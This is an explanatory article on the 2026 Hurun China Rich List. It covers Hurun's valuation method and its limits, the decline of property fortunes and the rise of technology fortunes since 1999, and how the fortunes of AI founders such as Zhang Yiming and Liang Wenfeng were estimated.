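# Rising technology fortunes and falling property and consumer fortunes on the 2026 Hurun China Rich List

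## How Hurun estimates fortunes

On 27 October 2026 the Hurun Research Institute published the 28th Hurun China Rich List, its yearly ranking of the largest personal and family fortunes in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and among Chinese people abroad. The institute found a record 1,529 people with at least 5 billion yuan. Its Chinese release, *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (新浪财经, 2026), put their combined wealth at 32 trillion yuan, 7% more than in 2025. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, described "a two-speed economy" in which fortunes in AI, semiconductors and robotics had grown, while many in consumer goods, property and traditional manufacturing had shrunk.

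Most of this wealth is in unsold shares, so Hurun has to estimate its value. A fortune can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how much a company makes or sells.

### The company behind the list

Hoogewerf started the list in 1999 to track the growth of private wealth in China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beijing now has more billionaires than New York City, study says*. Hurun Research Institute's *Hurun China Rich List 2024*, the English release for that year's ranking, describes his firm as a "research, media and investments group" with bases in Oxford, Shanghai and Mumbai. The firm, which carries his Chinese name, also ranks start-ups, philanthropists, artists, schools and law firms.

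Sponsorship is one of Hurun's sources of income. The carmaker Lexus was the exclusive sponsor in 2018 and 2019, and its name appeared in the list's title (Hurun Research Institute, *LEXUS*, 2019). In 2024 Hengchang Shaofang, a brand of the grain spirit baijiu, was in its fifth year as title sponsor. The 2024 release includes a statement from the brand's founder and a long account of its distilleries, advertising and prizes, including two of Hurun's own Best of the Best awards. Hurun released the 2025 list "in association with" the same brand. Hurun names no partner in its website summary of the 2026 list.

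The group also runs co-branded events and reports with banks, property developers and regional governments. In June 2026, for instance, Hurun and the insurer Prudential Hong Kong launched a guide to international schools, which Hurun Research Institute lists among its publications. Hurun does not say in its releases how much any partner pays. Its business benefits from records and famous names, which is a reason to read its commentary on the list with some caution. This is a weaker reason to doubt the valuations, because anyone can check the larger listed holdings against share prices.

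### Who the list covers and what counts as one entry

To make the 2026 list, a person needs a fortune of at least 5 billion yuan, or about US$740 million. In 2019 the cut-off was 2 billion yuan and 1,819 people met it, so comparing the number of people listed in different years can be misleading. Hurun values all holdings on a snapshot date, which was 15 August in 2019, 30 August in 2024, and 1 September in 2025 and 2026.

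Inclusion on the list depends more on the person than on where their business operates. Most people on the list live in mainland China, but the 2019 edition included Eric Yuan, the California-based founder of the video-meeting company Zoom, and five people of non-Chinese origin, among them Dan Friis of the clothing company Bestseller China. A fortune on the list may therefore come from a company that does little work in China.

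Hurun ranks families and couples together, though not in every case. Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2025* (2025) reproduces the previous year's top 100, in which Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei, the married owners of the chemicals and textiles group Hengli, share one entry. The Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing shares one with his elder son Victor, while his younger son Richard has his own. Three members of the Zhang family who hold stakes in the metals company Weiqiao Pioneering have separate entries. Hurun's treatment of a household can also change over time. It ranked the pharmaceutical entrepreneurs Sun Piaoyang and Zhong Huijuan as a couple in 2019, but in 2025 Sun had one entry and Zhong shared another with Sun Yuan.

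The 2025 table numbers entries from 1 to 100 and gives each couple a single number, so the 1,529 "people" of 2026 are probably 1,529 entries that cover a larger number of owners. The grouping matters most near the cut-off. Two siblings with 3 billion yuan each make the list only if Hurun treats them as one family rather than as two investors.

### From a shareholding to a fortune

Hurun's researchers first try to establish who owns what. According to the methodology note in the 2024 release, they travel around the country and check their information with entrepreneurs, local governments, industry experts, journalists, bankers and regulators, and against databases from earlier years. They then value each company and multiply that value by the person's stake.

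Hurun values a listed company at its market capitalisation (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) on the snapshot date. It values an unlisted company by comparing it with similar listed companies and applying the price-to-earnings ratio common in the industry, which is a company's value divided by its yearly profit. If listed makers of car parts trade at 20 times their profit, Hurun would value an unlisted one at about 20 times its profit. EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun's 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026) describes the same procedure for the 2026 list and adds that Hurun calculates changes from year to year in yuan. Finally, Hurun adds up a person's holdings, which may be in one company or several. In 2024, for example, it attributed 35% of the wealth of Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, to investments outside Alibaba and its financial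 affiliate Ant Group.

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio. In a hypothetical case, an unlisted company earns 1 billion yuan a year and its founder holds 40% of the shares.

| Yearly profit | Price-to-earnings ratio | Value of the company | Founder's 40% | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion yuan | 20 | 20 billion yuan | 8 billion yuan | Yes |
| 1 billion yuan | 12 | 12 billion yuan | 4.8 billion yuan | No |
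| 0.6 billion yuan | 20 | 12 billion yuan | 4.8 billion yuan | No |

In the second row, the founder drops off the list even though the company earns the same as before, because investors will now pay less for profits in that industry. In the third row, the business has become much worse, and the founder's fortune is the same as in the second row. A reader can't tell from the fortune alone which of these happened.

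The estimated fortune of a listed company's founder can also fall while the company grows, because the share price already reflects investors' expectations. Net profit at the battery maker CATL rose by 15% in the first half of 2024, yet Hurun's estimate for its founder, Robin Zeng, fell by 9% that year. The estimate for Colin Huang, founder of the e-commerce company Pinduoduo, also fell by 9% in a year when the company's revenue grew by 86%.

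Paper wealth is the estimated value of shares that the owner has not sold. The clearest example on the 2026 list is Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree. His company completed its listing (the first sale of its shares on a public exchange) in August. On the first day of trading, its market capitalisation reached 440 billion yuan and his stake was worth more than 130 billion. Hurun estimated his fortune at 69.5 billion as of 1 September. If Hurun had used prices from the day of the listing, its estimate would have been nearly twice as high for the same shares. He could not have sold his whole stake at that day's price, because selling so many shares at once would have driven the price down.

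The newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported in *胡润百富榜* (2026) that AI fortunes grew considerably between the 1 September snapshot and the list's publication eight weeks later.

### Where judgement comes in

Hurun acknowledges in its methodology note that valuing the fortunes "is as much an art as it is a science". Many young technology companies, for example, make no profit, so they can't be valued with a price-to-earnings ratio. The 2024 note has no rule for such companies. In practice, Hoogewerf refers to the company's valuation, which for a start-up is usually based on the price investors agreed to pay for a small part of it.

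Compilers of rich lists can value the same unlisted holding quite differently. In January 2026 Forbes estimated the wealth of Zhang Yiming, founder of the unlisted technology company ByteDance, at US$69.3 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts*. Hurun's estimate in its global ranking, which has a snapshot date of 15 January, was 14% higher at US$79 billion, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026*. Both ranked him first in China, but lower down, where many fortunes are close together, a 14% difference would move a person many places.

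Hurun also decides whether to count a holding. It left Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, off the 2025 list, and Hoogewerf explained a year later that the main reason was Liang's earlier statement that he would not commercialise the company. Yet Jing Daily's *ByteDance's Zhang Yiming tops Hurun's China rich list with $60B* (2025) reported that Liang had appeared in Hurun's global ranking in March 2025, which had a higher threshold (US$1 billion) than the China list published seven months later. Liang entered the 2026 list with 280 billion yuan, all of which counts as new wealth because his figure for 2025 was nil. This accounts for about 13% of the whole list's growth of 2.1 trillion yuan. The increase reflects both a steep rise in DeepSeek's valuation and Hurun's change of mind about counting his holding.

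### What the estimates leave out

Hurun admits that it misses people, "many of whom go to extraordinary lengths to hide their wealth". In its 2024 note, it mentions missing shareholders at ByteDance, Alibaba and the internet company Tencent, where a stake as small as 0.1% might be enough for a place on the list. It also names three executives who may belong on the list but whose holdings it cannot trace because they are held in employee share schemes: Zhang Ruimin of the appliance maker Haier, Peter Ma of the insurer Ping An and Sun Yafang of the telecoms company Huawei.

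Nobody knows how many people the list misses. Hoogewerf once called it "the tip of an iceberg" in a BBC interview that China Speakers Bureau quotes without a date, and the BBC's reporter wrote that he freely admitted to missing at least half of the truly wealthy. If that is roughly right, the length of the list depends partly on how many wealthy people Hurun can find. Stock market listings make them easier to find, because listed companies must disclose their main owners. In 2019, just after Shanghai opened its STAR Board for technology companies, the list included 22 shareholders of companies on the new market. Some of them may have been rich for years. A wave of stock market listings in one industry can therefore add names from that industry faster than its owners are getting richer.

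Debts are a more awkward gap. The 2024 note does not mention them or pledged shares, which an owner has put up as security for a loan. Suppose the founder in the example above has borrowed 3.5 billion yuan against the 8 billion stake. Subtracting the debt leaves 4.5 billion, below the cut-off, but a researcher who knows only the shareholding would still record 8 billion. If the share price then falls, the lender may sell the pledged shares, and the fortune can vanish much faster than it would from the price fall alone. Something similar may explain the largest exit of 2024. The owner of the Shenzhen company Amer had US$9.6 billion on the 2023 list and was gone a year later, after what Hurun called a credit crunch. Hurun's account does not make clear whether it had subtracted any of the owner's debts in 2023.

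### Main industries and cross-sector labels

Hurun classifies the people on the list in two ways, which press reports often confuse. One is by main industry. An industry's sector share is the percentage of people on the list who have it as their main industry, so the sector shares add up to 100%. In 2026 industrial products came first with 18.5%, ahead of consumer products with 9.7%, health with 8.3% and semiconductors with 6.9%.

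Hurun also gives some people a cross-sector label. 证券时报 lists nine of these labels, including AI (10.4% of the people on the list), new energy (6.5%), high-end equipment (6.4%) and robotics (4.9%). The labels overlap with the industries and can overlap with one another. Hurun attributes the size of the industrial products group partly to the growth of robotics, so a robot maker can count under both industrial products and the robotics label, and possibly under the AI label too if its robots run on AI.

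Adding the figures together is therefore a mistake. The shares for AI, semiconductors and robotics add up to 22.2% of the list, or about 339 people, but this is an upper limit that assumes nobody appears in more than one group. If everyone in semiconductors and robotics also carried the AI label, the true figure would be 10.4%, or about 159 people. The published percentages don't show where the true figure falls within this range.

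Sector shares also measure the number of people in each sector rather than their wealth, so Zhang Yiming, with 670 billion yuan, counts the same as someone with 5 billion.

Comparisons over time are also less reliable because the labels depend on how Hurun chooses to describe a business. In 2025 it filed ByteDance under social media. If it now treats the company as an AI business, the AI share rises without any new company. Sources also disagree about when AI fortunes first appeared on the list. According to 证券时报, nobody on the lists up to 2019 had AI as a main business, but in its release for 2019 Hurun Research Institute named Tang Xiao'ou of the facial-recognition company SenseTime as the leading figure of the "AI sector" on that year's list.

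## From property to technology on the lists of 1999 to 2025

The decline of property on Hurun's lists is too large to be explained by changes in labelling, though Hurun's labels may shift from year to year. Mainland developers made up about 30% of the top 100 in 2017 and 2018, and only one was left by 2025, according to *中国亿万富豪，有点不一样了……*, an essay on the business website Huxiu (TOP创新区研究院, 2026). Technology fortunes took many of their places, but the change was uneven. Internet founders lost heavily in the same year as developers, solar fortunes rose sharply and then collapsed, and the richest person on the 2025 list was the founder of a bottled water company.

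### The property years

In the early years, the people in first place came from many kinds of business. The brothers Liu Yonghao and Liu Yongxing led in 2001 with 8.3 billion yuan from animal feed, according to *Turnover at the top* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Ding Lei, founder of the internet company NetEase, reached first place at 32. Three property developers later led the list: Yang Huiyan of Country Garden in 2007, Wang Jianlin of Dalian Wanda in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and Xu Jiayin of Evergrande in 2017.

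The richest person in China changes too often to show which industry is strongest. In its 2024 release, Hurun Research Institute counted 18 people who had been the country's richest at some point since 1999, including three who led only between two editions of the list. The United States had four in the same period.

Property's share of the whole list, 20% in 2014 and 15% in 2019, is better evidence. Developers were therefore 1.5 to 2 times as common in the top 100 as on the whole list, which suggests that property produced unusually large fortunes as well as many of them. The number of rich people also rose fast. By Hurun's comparisons, about eight people had 5 billion yuan in 2004, about 440 in 2014 and about 875 in 2019.

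Developers could become rich quickly because they bought land mostly with borrowed money. Suppose a company pays 100 million yuan for a plot. The table shows how much of the plot's value is left for the owner once the loan is repaid, excluding interest and building costs.

| Price of the land | Owner put in 20 million, borrowed 80 million | Owner put in 50 million, borrowed 50 million |
|---|---|---|
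| Rises by 20% | 40 million (doubled) | 70 million (up 40%) |
| Stays the same | 20 million | 50 million |
| Falls by 20% | Nothing | 30 million (down 40%) |

Developers also sold most homes before building them. A buyer paid a deposit and took out a mortgage for the rest, so the developer had the money long before handing over the flat and could spend much of it on the next plot. While prices and sales were rising, each project helped to pay for another. But the developer owed flats to its customers as well as money to its lenders, and it needed new sales to finish the flats it had already sold.

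The stock market magnified the gains again. Founders often kept large stakes in their listed companies, and investors valued the shares based on the homes they expected the companies to sell in later years. The founders' fortunes fell when those expectations fell. Wang Jianlin's fortune shrank by 90% in the ten years to 2024.

### The borrowing limits and the campaign against internet platforms

In August 2020 China's central bank and housing ministry introduced borrowing limits for large developers, the "three red lines":

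- Liabilities, leaving out advance payments from home buyers, could not exceed 70% of assets.
- Net debt, meaning borrowing minus cash, could not exceed the company's own capital.
- Cash had to cover all short-term debt.

A developer that broke all three limits could not increase its debt, while one that met all three could increase it by up to 15% a year. The company in the example above, with 80 million yuan of debt and 20 million of its own money, breaks the first two limits. To meet them, it would have to give up most of the borrowing that let it double its money.

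The limits were hardest on companies that relied on new loans to repay old ones. Evergrande owed more than US$300 billion and began to miss bond payments in September 2021. In the list that Hurun published the following month, Xu Jiayin dropped from 5th place to 70th, and for the first time since 1999 the top ten included no property tycoon, as Fortune (2021) reported. Hurun listed Xu as under investigation in 2024. By October 2026 he was in prison, according to 凤凰网 (2026), in *中国富豪榜大洗牌，钱都流向了哪？*

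The government was cracking down on internet companies at the same time. Regulators halted Ant Group's listing in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021. On the 2021 list, Jack Ma's fortune was 36% smaller than a year earlier, and he fell from first place to fifth. Pony Ma of Tencent lost 19%. The worst loss that Fortune magazine described was in private tutoring, which the government nearly outlawed in July 2021. Zhang Bangxin of TAL Education lost 94% of his wealth and was left with US$890 million.

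Zhang Yiming's fortune tripled in the same year, to US$52.8 billion. ByteDance was growing very quickly, but the way it was valued may also have helped him. Bad news affected the share prices of Alibaba and Tencent at once, while the estimated value of ByteDance, which was unlisted, could change only when investors struck private deals.

Tencent's recovery shows how different the two industries' problems were. Its profits rose by 36% in the year before the 2024 list, and by 2025 Pony Ma was worth US$65.2 billion, about a third more than in 2021. Tencent stayed profitable throughout and did not need to keep borrowing to operate. Evergrande and similar developers had depended on loans and advance sales, and could no longer get enough of either.

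The Huxiu essay uses the economist William Baumol's 1990 theory to explain the move from property to technology. Baumol assumed that every society has roughly the same supply of ambitious, resourceful people, and that its rules determine whether they make money by innovating, by seeking favours or by plunder. TOP创新区研究院 argues that the red lines made property less rewarding, while government support and higher share prices made technology more rewarding.

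This explanation accounts well for why developers disappeared, but it is less convincing about where the technology founders came from, because many had chosen their business long before 2020. Robin Zeng founded CATL in 2011 and Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012, when property was still one of the surest ways to get rich in China. Government subsidies for electric cars helped CATL, but they began years before the campaign against developers' debt. The policies of 2020 and 2021 mostly changed which existing companies investors valued highly.

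### The shrinking lists of 2022 to 2024

The 2021 list was the first without a developer in the top ten. It had 1,465 people with at least 5 billion yuan, more than any earlier list, including 1,185 dollar billionaires (people with at least US$1 billion at the exchange rate of the snapshot date). Makers of solar panels, batteries and vaccines were near their peak, and their fortunes partly masked the losses in property. Many of these fortunes also fell over the next three years.

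| List | People with at least 5 billion yuan | Newcomers | Dropped off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,465 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,305 | 133 | 293 |
| 2023 | 1,241 | 115 | 179 |
| 2024 | 1,094 | 54 | 201 |
| 2025 | 1,434 | 376 | 38 |

Some of these figures are calculated by subtraction from totals in Hurun's 2024 release. The 2025 figures come from China Speakers Bureau's *Rupert Hoogewerf* (2025), a reprint of a report by the news service Yicai, and their sum differs from the total by two.

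In 2022, the combined wealth of the list fell by 18% to US$3.5 trillion, the largest decline since Hurun began the ranking. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) attributed the fall to the property crisis, stock market slumps during the crackdown on technology companies, and zero-Covid restrictions that disrupted factories and supply chains. These causes overlapped, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

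By 2024 the restrictions had ended, but the list was still shrinking. Share prices fell by 20% in Shenzhen and 9% in Shanghai in the year to August 2024. Solar manufacturers had lost as much as 80% of their wealth since 2021, battery makers about half and electric car makers about a quarter, as fierce competition led to a glut. Jiang Rensheng, whose company Zhifei makes vaccines, was US$16 billion poorer than at his peak in 2021.

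Property owners kept losing money too, and some former billionaires, such as Huang Wei of Xinhu, left the list. But industrial products and health had the most exits in 2024, with 16% and 11% of the 201 people who dropped off. The lists therefore shrank because valuations fell in much of the private sector, including several industries that the government was keen to promote.

Only 54 people joined the list in 2024, the fewest in twenty years. Hoogewerf attributed this to a slow economy and "only a handful of IPOs". Most of the newcomers came from Taiwan, where the boom in computing power had lifted share prices. The richest was 80-year-old Hsu Bang-fu of Fortune Electric, a Taiwanese maker of electrical equipment. Some of that year's new technology wealth therefore had little to do with the mainland economy.

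The number of dollar billionaires fell to 753, more than a third below the 2021 peak. Zhang Yiming took first place for the first time, with US$49.3 billion. This was less than he had when he ranked second three years earlier, although ByteDance's revenue had grown by 30% in its latest year, to US$110 billion.

Zhang Yiming led the 2024 list partly because Zhong Shanshan, founder of the bottled water company Nongfu Spring, had lost US$15.5 billion, the largest loss of the year. In February 2024 consumers had accused Nongfu Spring of disloyalty to China over its bottle designs, according to ABC News' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming tops China's rich list* (2024). The company's share price fell by 40%. Colin Huang of Pinduoduo was briefly China's richest person in the middle of the year, so three people held the position within ten months.

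Journalists often divide this history into stages. In *胡润百富榜里的十年*, 左阳天 (2026) identifies property, finance and traditional manufacturing as prominent from 2016 to 2018, followed by internet platforms, new energy and consumer electronics until 2023, and AI, chips and robots from 2024. This sequence roughly fits the best-known names, but it starts the AI period too early. Hoogewerf wrote in October 2024 that there were "no significant AI entrepreneurs on the list yet". The technology founders at the top that year had made their money mainly from short videos, games, online shopping and batteries.

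Hoogewerf also used the 2024 list to argue that a new generation had replaced the old one. Half of the people on it had not been there five years earlier, he wrote, and eight in ten had not been there ten years earlier. Turnover is certainly high, but later figures for the ten-year share make its exact size uncertain. That share was about 60% in 2025, according to the Huxiu essay, and 65% in 2026, according to 新浪财经. A fall from 80% to 60% is odd in a year with 376 newcomers. Some of the "new" people may have been returning after a few bad years, and the earlier lists that Hurun used for comparison differed in length.

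### The rebound of 2025

Most of the decline was reversed on the 2025 list. It had 1,434 people, 31% more than in 2024, and their combined wealth rose 42% to nearly 30 trillion yuan, China Daily reported.

The main cause was the stock market. Between the snapshot dates of the two lists, the main share indices rose by 36% in Shanghai, 42% in Hong Kong and 54% in Shenzhen. Total wealth on the list grew by about as much. Hoogewerf attributed the longer list mainly to the recovery in share prices, new people from technology companies and export growth, according to 陳 (2025), writing for the Taiwanese financial website 鉅亨網.

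The total also exaggerates how much richer people became, because it counts a newcomer's whole fortune as growth, as happened with Liang Wenfeng's in 2026. A newcomer whose fortune rose from 4 billion yuan to 5.5 billion adds the full 5.5 billion to the increase. The 376 newcomers must have added at least 1.9 trillion yuan, about a fifth of the total increase, and some of that wealth already existed in 2024.

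The number of people on the 2025 list was not a record, since Hurun counted 1,465 in 2021, although reports such as The Star's *China minted a new billionaire a day last year* (2025) and 陳 called it one. Total wealth in dollars was close to its 2021 level. It was about US$4.2 trillion (30 trillion yuan) in 2025, compared with about US$4.3 trillion in 2021, a figure implied by the 18% fall to US$3.5 trillion in 2022. The number of dollar billionaires, at 1,021, was still 14% below the peak, partly because the yuan had weakened. The rebound therefore brought the list roughly back to its 2021 level, with different industries on it.

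#### Water, toys and chips

Consumer companies produced some of the largest gains. Zhong Shanshan returned to first place with 530 billion yuan, 190 billion more than in 2024 and then a record for China's richest person (Xu, 2025, *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming*). Nongfu Spring's water sales were steady, and its newer drinks, such as the bottled tea Oriental Leaf, were selling more widely. Its share price rose by 80%. This was partly a recovery from the boycott, since an 80% rise after a 40% fall leaves a share only 8% above where it began.

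Wang Ning's rise owed much less to a low starting point, since his fortune had already grown by 72% in 2024, to US$3.9 billion. His company, Pop Mart, sells collectible toys, often in sealed boxes so that the buyer doesn't know which figure is inside. Its Labubu dolls then became a worldwide craze. By September 2025 he had 182 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and was 17th on the list. Investors were valuing Pop Mart on the expectation that the craze would last or that the company would find another.

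Other consumer businesses also did well. Xu Gaoming of Laopu Gold, which sells gold jewellery as a luxury brand, entered the top 100 directly with 69.5 billion yuan. The brothers Zhang Hongchao and Zhang Hongfu, whose drinks chain Mixue sells cheap ice cream and tea, each had US$8.42 billion in the table Caproasia published.

Lei Jun, founder of the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi, had the largest gain in yuan. His fortune grew by 196 billion yuan to 326 billion after Xiaomi's share price rose by 177%. Chen Tianshi of the AI chip designer Cambricon gained 148 billion. That summer, according to 陳, Cambricon's share price overtook that of the baijiu maker Kweichow Moutai. City News Service reports that Cambricon was briefly worth more than Moutai, but Moutai has many more shares, and its market capitalisation was still well over twice Cambricon's.

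Hurun also reported that 60% of the top 100 and more than half of the top ten were entrepreneurs in "new quality productive forces", the government's term for advanced industries such as AI, chips, robots and new energy. Hurun seems to have applied the term broadly, since only three of the top ten in 2025 were in batteries, cars or phones: Robin Zeng, Lei Jun and Li Shufu of the carmaker Geely. To reach more than half, it must also have counted some founders from games, social media, online shopping or household appliances.

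#### Sector shares in 2025

The main industries can be compared more reliably. The table shows Hurun's shares for 2024 and those TOP创新区研究院 gives for 2025. Each estimated number of people is the share multiplied by the length of that year's list. These estimates could be off by a few people because the 2025 percentages are second-hand and the 2024 ones are mostly round numbers.

| Main industry | Share in 2024 | People in 2024 | Share in 2025 | People in 2025 |
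|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 13% | about 142 | 16.5% | about 237 |
| Consumer goods | 11% | about 120 | 10.3% | about 148 |
| Health | 9.7% | about 106 | 9.8% | about 141 |
| Property | 9% | about 98 | 6.4% | about 92 |

Industrial products gained about 95 people, far more than any other industry in the table. The number of consumer goods fortunes grew by nearly a quarter that year, but their share of the list fell because the rest of the list grew faster.

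Property's share fell by more than a quarter in 2025, but the number of property owners hardly changed. If the number had stayed at 98, their share of the longer list would still have dropped to 6.8%, so most of the fall came from people in other industries joining the list. The earlier decline was much more serious, because property's share shrank from 15% to 9% between 2019 and 2024 and the largest developers lost most of their wealth.

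Property was still the fourth-largest industry on the list, having become scarce mainly at the top. Wu Yajun of Longfor was the only mainland developer left in the top 100, in 100th place with US$7.99 billion. Caproasia's table broadly matches this count. The one borderline case is Xu Hang, whose US$10.3 billion came from the medical equipment maker Mindray and the property company Parkland.

The lists show a collapse among mainland developers who built homes for sale, but Hong Kong's property families survived much better. Five of their members, including Peter Woo of Wheelock and Kwong Siu Hing of Sun Hung Kai, appear in the same table with "estate holding" as their industry. In 2024 Lee Shau-kee of Henderson Land entered the top ten for the first time, with a fortune 9% larger than the year before. Hong Kong developers were never subject to the mainland's red lines, and many also earn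 rent from offices and shopping centres.

#### The starting point for 2026

Hurun measures the gains and losses of 2026 against these unusually high values of September 2025. Measured from 2024, some of the losses become gains. Zhong Shanshan's fortune fell 23% in a year, from 530 billion yuan to 410 billion, but it was still about 20% above its 2024 value of 340 billion. Wang Ning's fortune has halved since the height of the Labubu craze, but he too is richer than in 2024. Mainland developers had no comparable boom in 2025, so a further loss in 2026 added to years of decline.

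## AI developers' fortunes, September 2025 to September 2026

Zhang Yiming of ByteDance had the largest gain on the 2026 list, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had the largest new fortune. Both own big stakes in unlisted companies that build AI models, so the estimates of their wealth are based on a few private share deals. The founders of two smaller developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, became rich through the stock market. All these fortunes depend heavily on what investors expect AI to earn in future, because developing the models costs a great deal and has so far brought in little profit.

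### ByteDance and Zhang Yiming

Zhang's fortune grew from 470 billion yuan to 670 billion in a year. Nearly all of his wealth is his stake in ByteDance, which owns the video platforms Douyin and TikTok and the AI assistant Doubao. Hoogewerf valued the company at 3.3 trillion yuan (US$495 billion) and put Zhang's stake at more than 20%, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026).

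The valuation is harder to check because Hoogewerf did not link it to a particular share sale, and buyers paid very different prices during the year. According to 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a Chinese trade-press commentary, the investment firm General Atlantic sold ByteDance shares in February at a valuation of US$550 billion. By June, private trades reportedly valued the company at more than US$600 billion.

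ByteDance itself was paying much less. In October it offered to buy back share options from current and former staff at US$241.35 a share, a price in circulation since early September, 凤凰网 reported. In November it planned to buy up to US$6 billion of shares from investors at a valuation of about US$400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. 钛媒体 gives the same price per share for the November buyback.

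The table shows what Zhang would be worth at each price, assuming a stake of 20.3% and an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Basis for the valuation | Value of ByteDance | Zhang's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Buybacks, October and November 2026 | US$400 billion | about 545 billion yuan |
| Hurun's estimate, September 2026 | US$495 billion | 670 billion yuan |
| General Atlantic's sale, February 2026 | US$550 billion | about 750 billion yuan |
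| Private trades, June 2026 | over US$600 billion | over 815 billion yuan |

Zhang would be the richest person in China in every row, because he would have more than the 410 billion yuan of Zhong Shanshan, who is in second place. But the size of Zhang's gain depends heavily on which price is used.

Hurun's figure lies between the two kinds of price, both of which are open to bias. A company that buys its own shares has a reason to pay as little as possible, and staff who want cash have few other buyers. ByteDance also limits how much they can sell. For one common type of option, staff can sell back half of each batch when it vests (becomes theirs) and another 10% after each full year. Outside investors may pay extra because so few shares are for sale.

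In 2025, Hurun's estimate was much closer to ByteDance's buyback price. The company paid US$200.41 a share that year, implying a valuation of about US$330 billion. At the exchange rate then, a 20.3% stake was worth about 480 billion yuan, and Hurun estimated Zhang's fortune at 470 billion. If Hurun had used the buyback price in both years, his gain would have been about 65 billion yuan instead of 200 billion. Unless his stake also changed, most of the recorded gain therefore comes from a gap that opened between Hurun's valuation and the buyback price.

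#### How much of the gain came from AI

According to Fortune, Hoogewerf attributed almost all of the growth in Zhang's wealth to AI. He also noted that Doubao is the most widely used AI assistant in China. But Doubao's popularity does not show how much money it makes, and most of ByteDance's income comes from other sources.

In the first half of 2026, ByteDance had revenue of about US$120 billion, 30% more than a year earlier, according to 钛媒体. Shoppers bought US$50.3 billion of goods through TikTok Shop, up 92%, and sales in the United States more than doubled. Most of that money goes to the sellers rather than to ByteDance. TikTok's American advertising revenue is forecast to reach US$13.4 billion in 2026, up from US$11.8 billion.

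By contrast, heavy spending on language and video models, Doubao and cloud services reduced ByteDance's net profit slightly, to about US$20 billion. Its profit margin was 16.7%, compared with 21% in 2024. 钛媒体 reports that ByteDance's founder told staff the company would catch up with the most advanced AI developers in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. In September, ByteDance also took out a US$29.6 billion loan linked to AI data centres, after first seeking US$20 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

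The best argument for Hoogewerf's remark is that investors expect these costs to pay off. Hurun's valuation of ByteDance rose by about 52% in dollars while the company's profit fell, and hopes for AI are a plausible reason.

ByteDance's revenue growth weakens the case that AI explains almost all of Zhang's gain. If the company's value had risen only as fast as its revenue, by 30%, Zhang would have had about 575 billion yuan, and his gain would have been roughly half the recorded one. Some of that revenue may have come from AI products, and AI also helps choose the videos and advertisements users see, so nobody outside the company can precisely separate the effect of AI from that of revenue growth. Politics probably mattered too. 钛媒体 suggests that the investors who paid General Atlantic's price were also counting on less uncertainty over TikTok abroad and a yearly profit of US$48 billion.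 ByteDance now holds 19.9% of a joint venture for TikTok's data security in the United States, which 新浪财经 values at about US$14 billion.

AI may well explain why outside investors valued ByteDance so highly in 2026, but it does not explain the company's buyback price, which rose 20%, more slowly than revenue.

### DeepSeek and Liang Wenfeng

Liang's fortune of 280 billion yuan has a clearer basis, because investors had recently bought shares in DeepSeek for the first time. He made his money in quantitative trading, which uses computer models to choose investments. He founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015 and DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with R1, an AI model that anyone could download.

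DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 at a valuation of over US$50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Its founder, Liang, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan, while Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (China Money Network, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) explained that leading the round also helped Liang keep control of the company.

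Company records make it possible to check the valuation. In July, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that a partnership set up for most of the outside investors held 8.52% of DeepSeek and the national AI fund held another 0.28%. The calculation is as follows:

- Without Liang's 20 billion yuan, the outside investors paid about 30 billion.
- They received 8.8% of the company, which implies a total value of about 340 billion yuan, or US$51 billion.
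- Tencent paid about 10 billion for a third of the partnership, or 2.8% of DeepSeek. This implies about 355 billion yuan.

Liang's 280 billion yuan is about 80% of either figure. This is consistent with TechNode's *deepseek founder liang wenfeng joins global billionaires list* (2025), which reports that Hoogewerf put Liang's stake at over 80% in March 2025. Hurun therefore seems to have valued his stake at the price of the June funding round. The estimate is reasonable, but it values all of Liang's shares at a price that investors paid for less than a tenth of the company. It also includes the 20 billion yuan he invested, which he already had in some other form.

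Three more DeepSeek shareholders, Zheng Dawei, Li Huan and Chen Zhe, joined the list at the same time, 证券时报 reported. At the June price, a stake of about 1.5% was enough to reach the cut-off.

#### Whether to count Liang

Compilers disagreed widely about Liang's wealth before the funding round. The table includes an estimate by New Fortune, the publisher of a rival ranking.

| Published | Ranking | Liang's fortune |
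|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hurun's global list | 33 billion yuan |
| June 2025 | New Fortune | 184.6 billion yuan |
| October 2025 | Hurun China Rich List | Not listed |
| October 2026 | Hurun China Rich List | 280 billion yuan |

*ByteDance's Zhang Heads Fortune 500 Wealth Creation List* (An, 2025) reported that New Fortune had placed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in its top ten. New Fortune's estimate of his wealth, given in Webull's *The 2025 New Wealth Creation List is released*, was more than five times Hurun's from three months earlier. No outside investor had yet paid for a stake in DeepSeek, so both compilers had to guess what the company was worth.

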